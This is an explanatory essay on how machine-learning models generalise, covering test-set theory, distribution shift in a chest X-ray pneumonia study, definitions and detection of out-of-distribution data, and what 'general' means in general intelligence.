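# General intelligence, unfamiliar situations and out-of-distribution generalisation

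## Training data, test data and the assumption that they match

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. Generalisation is success on cases that the program did not meet while it was learning, so almost every useful claim about such a program is a claim about generalisation. People often take the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations as a mark of general intelligence, and they cite test results as evidence that a machine has or lacks this ability. How much a test result can prove depends on how the test items relate to the examples that the machine learned from.

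In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At the NIH and Mount Sinai, they put 70 per cent of the patients into a training group and kept 20 per cent for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

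The network trained on NIH scans scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. The network trained on Mount Sinai scans scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Neither network did significantly worse on Indiana patients than on new patients from the hospital where its training scans were taken, but only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the margin of error is wide.

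None of the test scans was in the training data, but the Mount Sinai scans were also a new kind of example for the network trained on NIH scans. Scans from held-back NIH patients came from the same hospital as the training data, whereas Mount Sinai's patients were about sixteen years older on average, and 34.2 per cent of its scans carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH.

### Training error and expected error

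The standard theory of machine learning deals with new examples of the same kind as those used in training. A *model* is a function h that takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and returns a prediction h(x). The *training set* consists of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each of which pairs an input with its correct answer, or label. A learning algorithm uses the training set to choose h from many candidate functions.

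A *loss function* ℓ assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other tasks need different losses. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade and a missed fire costs 3,000,000 for the house.

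The *training error* is the average loss on the training set S:

Lₛ(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

The *expected error* is the average loss over everything that the source of the examples could produce, with each possibility weighted by its probability. The theory treats that source as a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and labels, the *training distribution*:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], where (X, Y) is a random draw from P

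Under the zero-one loss, the training error is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong, and the expected error is the probability that it gets the next draw wrong. Users care about the expected error, but nobody can compute it because nobody knows P. The difference between the two errors, L(h) − Lₛ(h), is the *generalisation gap*.

The gap is usually positive, because the algorithm picked h for doing well on the training set. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck, and the selectors will send the wrong person.

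*Overfitting* is the same problem in a learning algorithm. The model fits accidents of the training sample, so its training error is low but its expected error is high. An extreme case is a program that gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient on file. Its training error is zero because every patient on file is most similar to himself, so that error gives no indication of how well the program will diagnose new patients.

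The usual remedy is a *held-out test set*, a set of examples that play no part in choosing the model. The average loss on these examples, called the test error, is used to estimate the expected error. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the dominance of this method to DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. DARPA had spent years funding artificial intelligence research that promised a lot, and had little means of checking whether those promises were kept. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete tasks with public training data and to score entries on data the entrants had not used.

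### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

A test error is measured on a finite number of examples, so chance can push it up or down. The *i.i.d. assumption* (independent and identically distributed) makes it possible to calculate by how much. The assumption is that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Suppose that the assumption holds and that the loss is zero-one. Marking one test item is then like tossing a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability L(h), and marking the whole test amounts to estimating the bias of the coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of 1963, limits how far such an average can stray:

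Probability that |test error − L(h)| ≥ ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²)

To get 95 per cent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n). With 10,000 test items this comes to √(3.69/20,000), or 0.0136. A model that gets 8 per cent of the 10,000 items wrong therefore has an expected error between about 6.6 and 9.4 per cent. The confidence attaches to the drawing of the test set: at least 95 per cent of such test sets would put the measured figure within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Precision is expensive, since the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. A test of 100 items has a margin of 13.6 points. (An AUC is a score over pairs of scans and not an average of losses, so its margin needs a different formula, but the reasoning is similar.)

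*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that the bound holds for a model of any size, trained with any algorithm on any training set, provided that the test items are an i.i.d. sample from the distribution of interest. The pneumonia network had almost seven million adjustable parameters and nobody could predict its behaviour from them, yet a few thousand new scans are enough to estimate how often it will err. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that if theory offered usable guarantees in advance, we would hardly need test sets.

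Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice for test results to indicate how a model will perform on new data from the same distribution: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them, which is the only condition that is easy to check.

A test set stops being independent of the model as soon as somebody uses it to make a choice about the model. If a team compares two methods on the test set and keeps the better one, the winner's test error tends to underestimate its true error. This bias is small when the candidates are fixed in advance. For a thousand such models and 10,000 test items, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of 2.3 points that covers all of them at once, compared with 1.4 points for a single model. On a public benchmark, though, each team sees earlier results before it builds its next model, so this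 calculation no longer applies.

Seldin concludes that researchers have heavily overfitted many popular public datasets, but evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, suggests otherwise. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet in 2019 using the original method for collecting images, then tested well-known models on the new version. The models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their ranking, and newer models lost less than older ones. If years of competition had fitted the models to the old test set, the newer ones should have lost at least as much. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two collections were made. This is rather worrying for the i.i.d. assumption, since even a deliberate copy of a dataset may not come from the same distribution.

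The examples may also not be independent. The NIH collection holds 112,120 scans from only 30,805 patients, and two scans of the same chest have a lot in common. Zech and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's scans in the same group, so that no patient appeared in both the training set and the test set. The test set still contained multiple scans of some patients, however, so it provided less information than the same number of scans from different patients would. In the extreme case, 10,000 copies of one scan provide no more information than a single copy.

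### New examples and new kinds of example

In this standard setting, an "unseen" test item is a new draw from the same source. The theory does not specify how similar it must be to the training items. If a source produces only ten distinct inputs, all equally likely, a training set of a few hundred draws will almost certainly contain all ten. Every test item will then repeat a training item, and Hoeffding's inequality will still hold. X-rays do not repeat in this way because two scans practically never match pixel for pixel.

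Most new examples drawn from a distribution are typical of it, and unusual ones appear only as often as the source produces them. A model can therefore fail on every case of a condition that affects one patient in a thousand and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use "unseen" in a much more demanding sense, for kinds of input that were absent from the training data, such as scans taken under another hospital's protocols or driving conditions that are new to a self-driving car. Such inputs are called *out-of-distribution* because they come from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Garov and Chaudhuri add that the assumption of a single shared distribution rarely holds in practice. Zech and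 colleagues use "previously unseen" both for new scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data and for scans from other hospitals, and distinguish the two by calling a test "internal" or "external".

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two inferences that a researcher can draw from a test score. A generalisation inference concerns further data from the same population, while an extrapolation inference concerns other datasets. The three conditions above support only the generalisation inference. To extrapolate, a researcher needs separate evidence that performance holds up when the data change.

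In further experiments, Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It scored 0.931 on new patients from the same pool, far above either single-hospital network, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks.

In the pooled data, pneumonia labels were so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network can apply this rule because the hospital is easy to recognise. In a separate test, a network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the scans from these two hospitals, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

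To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pool and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pool and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, so the drop there is less certain than the rise on the pool, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is clear.

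As Zech and colleagues point out, this is not overfitting. The score of 0.899 came from held-out patients, so it is a fair estimate of how the network would do on more patients from that pool. The rule "Mount Sinai scans are more likely to show pneumonia" is true in that pool, but it does not help tell one Indiana patient from another. COVID-19 classifiers behaved similarly. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reproduced the extremely high scores of earlier work when the training and test scans came from the same dataset, but found much lower scores when the scans came from different datasets.

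### How language models complicate the picture

A researcher with a collection of X-rays can split it at random into training and test sets and know which scans are in each. This is rarely possible with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous quantities of text, which Oren, Meister and colleagues describe in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* as barely curated and as the developers' "secret sauce". Benchmark authors separately write or collect the test items, which are exam questions, mathematical problems and programming tasks. Because the training and test data don't come from a random split, there is no reason to expect them to share a distribution.

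Outsiders cannot easily verify that the model is independent of the test either. The training text may contain the test items, which is called contamination. Even if it does not, developers can prepare a model for the kind of task it will be tested on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". They do not regard it as malpractice, but they find that it distorts comparisons, since one family of models may look better than another only because it was trained more on such tasks.

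Hoeffding's inequality still holds for any training set. A model's score on 10,000 questions therefore estimates how it would do on further questions from the same population, if the questions are a random sample of that population and the model is independent of them. But the calculation no longer involves the training distribution. A model trained on thousands of similar problems and a model trained on nothing like them could both score 90 per cent, and an outsider could not tell from the score alone which was which.

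## What "out-of-distribution" means in machine learning

To call data out-of-distribution (OOD) is to compare the training distribution P with Q, the distribution of the cases that the system meets later. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual condition, which is that the two distributions of inputs and labels differ:

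P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y)

Almost any change in the data meets this condition. A hospital's Q changes if it treats slightly more men than it did last year, or if it starts to X-ray horses. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, the label "OOD" also doesn't specify what has changed, and a system that works well after one change may fail after another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

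P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), can be factored in two ways. The first is P(X)P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) how likely each label is for a given input. The second is P(Y)P(X | Y), where P(Y) describes how common each label is and P(X | Y) how likely each input is for a given label. The standard types of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

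*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, a network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might be trained at a hospital with mostly young patients and then used at one with mostly old patients. The new scans will show more enlarged hearts and worn spines, but a scan of a given appearance is as likely as before to come from somebody with pneumonia.

*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. In a bad winter more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on a scan as in summer.

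*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same scan should now get a different label. This would happen if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, under which a faint shadow no longer counts.

These changes often occur together. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "general distribution shift" for cases where inputs and labels both shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) warns that many methods assume a fixed P(Y | X) and that this assumption is easy to violate. When the label causes the input, as when a disease causes a shadow on a scan, it is more sensible to expect P(X | Y) to stay fixed.

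Suppose that, at every hospital, a certain shadow appears on 80 per cent of scans with pneumonia and 10 per cent of scans without it. At the NIH, where 1.2 per cent of scans show pneumonia, a scan with the shadow has an 8.9 per cent chance of being a real case. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2 per cent do, the chance is 80.6 per cent. The right probability for the same scan therefore differs by a factor of nine, even though the disease looks the same at both hospitals.

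A pure label shift can make a network's probabilities inaccurate without changing how well it ranks scans. The AUC measures this ranking by comparing the network's scores for a random scan with pneumonia and a random scan without it, so it depends only on P(X | Y), which a pure label shift leaves unchanged. Mount Sinai's higher rate of pneumonia therefore cannot by itself explain the NIH network's lower AUC there.

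### New proportions and new inputs

Covariate shift can mean that a model receives familiar inputs in new proportions, or that it receives inputs that the training source never produces. The first is much easier to handle.

Suppose that a network misreads 5 per cent of scans from patients under 60 and 20 per cent of scans from older patients. At the training hospital 10 per cent of patients are 60 or over, so the network's expected error there is 6.5 per cent. At a new hospital 70 per cent are 60 or over, and the expected error rises to 15.5 per cent. Nobody needs labelled scans from the new hospital to work this out. It is enough to reweight the old test results by how much more common each kind of input has become:

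L_Q(h) = E[w(X) × ℓ(h(X), Y)], where (X, Y) is a random draw from P and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

Each younger patient gets a weight of 1/3 and each older patient a weight of 7. The estimate is less precise than an ordinary test because the 100 older patients in a test of 1,000 scans account for most of the result.

Now suppose the new hospital also treats children and the training hospital never did. P(x) is zero for a child's scan, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Such inputs lie outside the *support* of P, the set of inputs to which P gives non-zero probability. The test results for adults contain no information about children's scans unless we assume something about how children resemble adults.

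The edge of the support is hard to find in practice. A finite sample cannot show whether an input has probability zero or one in a billion, and the exact same X-ray image almost never appears twice. Researchers therefore talk about kinds of input, such as "children's scans", and whether an input counts as outside the support depends on how they define those kinds.

### Farquhar and Gal's four types

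Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition of OOD as a difference in distribution. They argue that the term is ambiguous, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when it holds only in limited cases. For example, one team may show that its network works on blurred X-rays, and another that its network works on X-rays from a foreign hospital. Both can claim robustness to OOD data, though neither result implies the other.

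The definition is also too broad. It counts Recht and colleagues' careful copy of ImageNet as OOD, although they were trying to reproduce the original distribution. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already objected to treating any second dataset as OOD. They wanted OOD data to differ in meaning, within a stated context. In object recognition, for example, an unknown kind of object matters more than a change in picture quality.

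Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and they offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers. Taking the names at their plain meaning, the X-ray network could meet all of them:

- Transformed: somebody blurs or rotates the scans from the training hospital. ImageNet-C, which Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, cites as an example of distribution shift, applies synthetic corruptions to ImageNet photographs in this way and keeps their labels.
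- Related: the scans come from another hospital, which has its own patients and machines but the same diseases.
- Complement: the scans show what the training data left out, such as a disease that is not on the network's list of labels.
- Synthetic: somebody constructs the scans, for example with an image generator.

What counts as success depends on the type. Blurring a scan doesn't change its correct label, so researchers can easily produce thousands of test items, but developers can just as easily train on blurred scans. Scans from another hospital are a more realistic test, but patients' ages, disease prevalence and equipment all change at once, so nobody can tell which change made the network less accurate. When a scan shows a disease that the network has no label for, any diagnosis it gives will be wrong, so it can succeed only by declining to answer.

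Constructed data let the researcher decide exactly what changes between training and testing. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses a dataset of coloured handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label better than shape does during training. The relation between colour and label is reversed at test time, so a network that relied on colour fails. The cause of this failure is clear, whereas it would not be if a network failed in a new hospital.

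### Why a single input is not OOD by itself

P ≠ Q means that two data sources differ, which doesn't establish whether a single X-ray is OOD. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* notes that a sample can be OOD relative to one dataset and in-distribution relative to another. Even with both sources fixed, some inputs could have come from either. For example, many scans from Mount Sinai would look ordinary at the NIH.

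Using low probability density to identify OOD inputs can give backwards results, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) show with a small example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Density, written p(x), measures how tightly a distribution packs its probability around the point x. The method fits a model of p(x) to the training data and calls an input OOD when its density is low.

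Let the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the familiar bell curve. The logarithm of its density at x is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2

The first term is −0.92 for every x. For the training distribution, x² averages 1, so the average log density is −0.92 − 0.5, or about −1.42. If the OOD data come from a much narrower normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, then x² averages 0.01, and their average log density *under the training distribution* is −0.92 − 0.005, or about −0.92. The OOD data get a higher density than the training data because they all sit near the peak of the training distribution's bell curve.

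The same thing happens with real images. As Zhang and Wischik report, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the house-number images having roughly the same average as the photographs but varying less, so that they sit inside the photographs' distribution like the narrow bell curve inside the wide one.

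Zhang and Wischik argue that when there are many dimensions, a region can have high density and still contain almost no samples, so the model can assign high density to house numbers even though it has never seen one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a standard normal distribution with that many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies in a thin shell about 55 units away, because the region near the centre has so little volume. The point with the highest density is therefore unlike anything in the training set.

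Low density is still useful for finding outliers, which are values that a distribution seldom produces. But an outlier may come from the training distribution, and OOD data need not contain any outliers.

For deciding between two sources, Zhang and Wischik recommend the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), the density of x under the other source divided by its density under the training source. If a share α of all inputs comes from Q, then

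Probability that x came from Q = α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

In the bell-curve example, the ratio at x = 0 is 10. If half of all inputs come from the narrow source, an input of exactly 0 has a 91 per cent chance of coming from it. If only one input in a hundred comes from the narrow source, the chance is 9 per cent. At x = 0.3 the ratio is 0.12, and the chance is 10 per cent if the two sources supply equal shares of inputs. The chance that an input came from the narrow source therefore depends on the input, what the alternative source is and how often that alternative supplies inputs.

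Usually nobody knows Q, so a detector needs a stand-in for it. Zhang and Wischik show that several published fixes to the density method amount to likelihood ratios with different stand-ins for Q. One fix adds the compressed image's size in bits to the image's log density, because simple images tend to get high densities regardless of what they show. Using density alone is equivalent to using a stand-in that is spread evenly over all possible inputs.

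### Extrapolation and the convex hull

People also describe unfamiliarity geometrically, by distinguishing interpolation (filling in between known examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them). The common formal definition uses the *convex hull* of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull runs from the smallest value to the largest. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gave the hull a key role in assessing how well algorithms generalise.

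Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that practically every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data once there are more than about a hundred dimensions. This is because a point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. Suppose that an image has 3,072 independent values and the training set has 1,000 images. The chance that every value in a new image falls between the smallest and largest training values for that position is about 0.2 per cent. The hull is smaller than the box defined by those limits, so the chance that the image falls inside the hull is even lower.

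Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points goes to 1 if the number of training points is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is below. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit as d goes to infinity.

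They also tested real images, using a network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 numbers and keeping a random few of these. With 10 numbers per image, 90 per cent of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30.

Since networks do very well on such test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. The test images came from the usual benchmark collections, so "extrapolation" in this sense happens even when training and test data match, and the paper's title is not evidence that networks can handle unfamiliar situations. An image can also be inside the hull and still be unfamiliar. The average of two training chest X-rays is inside by definition, but it is a double exposure that no hospital would produce.

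Whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data also depends on how one describes the data. Suppose the training points lie on a circle, and a new point lies on the circle between two of them. The new point is between its neighbours if points are described by their angle, but it is outside the hull if they are described by their horizontal and vertical position, because straight lines between points on a circle run inside the circle.

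Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) uses this dependence to reply to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compressed the activity of each network's last hidden layer from 128 numbers to as few as possible without hurting its accuracy. Four or eight numbers were enough, and in that smaller space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull, which counts as interpolation under Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

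Bonnasse-Gahot also considers the definition a poor one. When he reduced each image to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which let him compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did. Images far from any training example were at risk of error even inside the hull, while those just outside it but close to a training example were usually classified correctly. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) similarly found that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images in pixel space, but not too far from it.

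Distance to the training data is a more useful measure than the convex hull, though Bonnasse-Gahot tested it only on small networks and simple images. He measured distance in a space the network had learned, and the better networks placed new images closer to old ones. How near a new case is to past experience therefore depends partly on what the learner has learned from that experience.

### Detecting an OOD input and answering it correctly

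Research on *OOD detection* aims to flag out-of-distribution inputs, while research on *OOD generalisation* aims to make systems respond to them correctly. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a typical detector, which computes a score S(x) for each input and reports OOD if the score is below a threshold λ, and in-distribution otherwise.

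Being able to detect unfamiliar inputs does not make a system good at handling them, or vice versa. In Zech and colleagues' experiments, the source hospital was easy to recognise, so an alarm for scans from other hospitals would have been simple to build, but diagnosing those scans was harder. If a network reads scans from a new hospital as well as it reads familiar ones, such an alarm is just a nuisance.

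*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a popular approach in which researchers train a classifier on in-distribution data and then use its uncertainty or its internal features to spot OOD inputs. *Position*, a paper on the same approach, objects that neither uncertainty nor distance in feature space is the same as being OOD. A borderline case of pneumonia from the training hospital should make a network uncertain, although it is in-distribution. A network that has only ever chosen between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" may be quite sure about an X-ray of a knee, which is OOD. According to *Position*, larger models and more data do not solve this problem.

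A user usually wants to know whether to trust the answer. Guerin (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore proposes judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. His experiments showed that good OOD-detection scores can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors.

Some researchers have gone further and changed the meaning of the label. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work that labels an input OOD if the model misclassifies it and in-distribution if the model gets it right. This may be convenient for building monitors, but it makes the term useless for studying generalisation, because models then fail on OOD inputs by definition.

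### Worst-case error over a family of environments

To say that a model generalises out of distribution, one has to say to which distributions. The usual formulation, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, starts from a family 𝓕 of environments. Each environment e, such as a hospital, has its own distribution Pₑ over inputs and labels, and Lₑ(h) is the expected error of the model h in that environment. The OOD error of h is its error in the worst environment in the family:

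L_𝓕(h) = max over e in 𝓕 of Lₑ(h)

A model generalises well over 𝓕 if this number is low. The model must handle a new test environment without having seen any examples from it, labelled or unlabelled.

If 𝓕 contains every possible distribution, no model can do well on all of them. For any model h and input x, 𝓕 includes an environment that always produces x with a label other than h(x), so the model's error there is 100 per cent. Less contrived environments cause the same problem. Suppose every adult X-ray has the same label in two possible worlds, but a certain pale shadow in an infant's chest means pneumonia in one world and is the thymus, a gland that is large in small children, in the other. A training set of adult scans is the same in both worlds, so it can't be used to determine which one the model is in. Any firm answer about the shadow is wrong in one of the worlds, and a coin toss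 is wrong half the time in both.

A guarantee thus requires restricting 𝓕, which has to be done through an assumption about the world. One option is to let 𝓕 contain only mixtures of the training environments. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its parts, so no mixture has a higher error than the worst training environment. This is easy to check, but a guarantee for mixtures of the NIH and Mount Sinai covers Indiana only if Indiana is such a mixture. Another option is to fix P(Y | X) and let P(X) change by a limited amount, which excludes concept shift by assumption.

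*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses a larger family of environments than mixtures of the training ones. Its method assumes that new environments will differ in the same ways that the training environments differ from each other, but possibly by more. Suppose that network A misclassifies 10 per cent of scans at one hospital and 20 per cent at another, while network B misclassifies 21 per cent at both. A has the lower worst-case error over mixtures of the two hospitals, at 20 per cent. But if a new hospital may lie as far beyond the second as the second lies from the first, A's projected error is 30 per cent and B's is still 21, so the method selects B. It deliberately accepts more errors at the training hospitals to keep the error rate more even across hospitals. The projection can require negative probabilities for some inputs, in which case it corresponds to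 no real hospital.

The choice of family can therefore reverse which of two models is more robust, and a claim of robustness means little unless its author names the family. Wibowo and colleagues make this complaint about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They list five things that can change between training and use: the starting state, what the program observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. None of the studies they selected tested a change in what the program observes or how its actions are carried out. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, the ranking of methods varied with what had changed, and no method was always best.

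### Foundation models

A *foundation model* is trained on a broad mixture of data and then adapted or prompted for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. This broad training increases *coverage*, the extent to which the training examples include the cases, or parts of cases, that the model is later given. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes OOD generalisation for these models as robustness in "new, unseen environments", but it has become much harder to say which environments are new.

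Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that foundation models have several training distributions. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, fine-tuning uses examples of instructions and good responses, and later training may use human preferences. The same input can be in-distribution for one stage and out-of-distribution for another. For example, a programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but no fine-tuning examples. If the model mishandles the request, it probably has the relevant knowledge but fails to follow the instructions.

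Wang and colleagues define an input as OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for instance because its density is below a threshold. Using a density threshold has the same problem as in the house-number example. People who cannot see the pretraining data also cannot apply the definition.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several things besides the input that can shift: the rule of the task, the style of the prompt, the tools available to the model and the safety policy it must follow. A model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the user's goal or hidden assumptions change. Concept shift is routine here, since the correct answer to a question such as "Who is the prime minister?" can change while the question stays the same.

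This example supports part of Wang and colleagues' main argument, which is that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact that is absent from all the data used to make the adjustment. The system therefore needs outside help, such as a search engine, or has to report that it lacks the answer. This is surely right about yesterday's news. But a model can lack this information without the question being of an unfamiliar kind, since its training data may contain thousands of similar questions.

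They also stress that nobody can list in advance every shift a widely used model will encounter. This is a problem for the worst-case definition, because there is then no family 𝓕 to take the maximum over. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the data a deployed model encounters may depend on its earlier behaviour, and compares testing such a model to monitoring a moving system.

Several recent works treat being OOD as a matter of degree. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) has models apply operations to a short string of letters. One operation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. The four grades of test range from exactly the operations used in training to operations the model has never seen. The two grades in between are called compositional and partially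 OOD, and in the partially OOD tests only part of a sequence appeared in training. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), by contrast, calls every combination of concepts missing from the training set OOD, which brings the term close to "unseen".

Lin and colleagues argue that the boundary is ill-defined for vision-language models, which process both images and text. Older benchmarks made OOD data by adding categories absent from training, but a model trained on a vast collection of captioned images has no definite list of categories. They ask instead how well training has taught the model to link an object to its name. A chair might be OOD in their sense if it stands unnoticed at the edge of a picture or has a bizarre shape, even though chairs are common in the training data.

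Lin and colleagues found such objects by scoring images with models trained to match pictures and captions, keeping the weakly matched objects and having people check the selection. The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and the ten models they tested did notably worse on it than on ordinary images. The selection favoured objects that similar models match poorly, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers support the OOD label with statistical checks, including one that found negligible overlap with the training data of open-source models. Even so, the result is better evidence of weak spots in current models than of how those models respond to a new distribution.

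One measure of how far OOD a data source is from another is *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. When losses run from 0 to 1, a model's expected error cannot differ between the sources by more than this distance. In the earlier example, the share of patients aged 60 or over rose from 10 to 70 per cent. If nothing else changed, the distance is at most 0.6, so the error could have changed by at most 60 percentage points. It rose by 9. If the share had risen to only 11 per cent, the error could not have changed by more than one point.

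This guarantee is usually uninformative for images. The distance between the NIH and Mount Sinai scans is close to its maximum of 1 because the two sets are easy to tell apart. A distance of 1 allows any change in error, yet the NIH network's AUC was only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai. Measures that ignore irrelevant marks in the corner of a scan might track performance better, but someone must first decide which marks are irrelevant.

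## What "general" means in general intelligence

People call a system "general" in two senses. In the *breadth sense*, the system is competent across many kinds of task. In the *adaptation sense*, it can become competent at tasks it had no preparation for. Both senses describe the system being tested, whereas "out-of-distribution" describes a test case by comparing its source with the training data.

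Definitions of artificial intelligence have differed since the early days of the field on whether a machine must handle tasks it wasn't prepared for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts the views of two of the field's founders, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". A separate hand-written routine for each task would satisfy that definition. McCarthy, in a paraphrase by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, wanted machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

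A system can be general in one sense without being general in the other. Imagine a program that has learned a thousand tasks, from translating Danish to reading X-rays, and whose developers have then frozen its parameters and given it no memory. Despite its breadth, it cannot adapt to a new card game, and will play as badly after ten thousand rounds as it did at the start. A program that has so far learned only chess, but could learn the card game in an afternoon, is adaptable even though it lacks breadth.

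Real systems come close to the second case if one separates a learning algorithm from the programs it produces. According to *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, went on to break records in chess, and the same algorithm also learned to play Atari video games. But a network trained only on Go can't play chess, so the algorithm is more general than any one network it produces.

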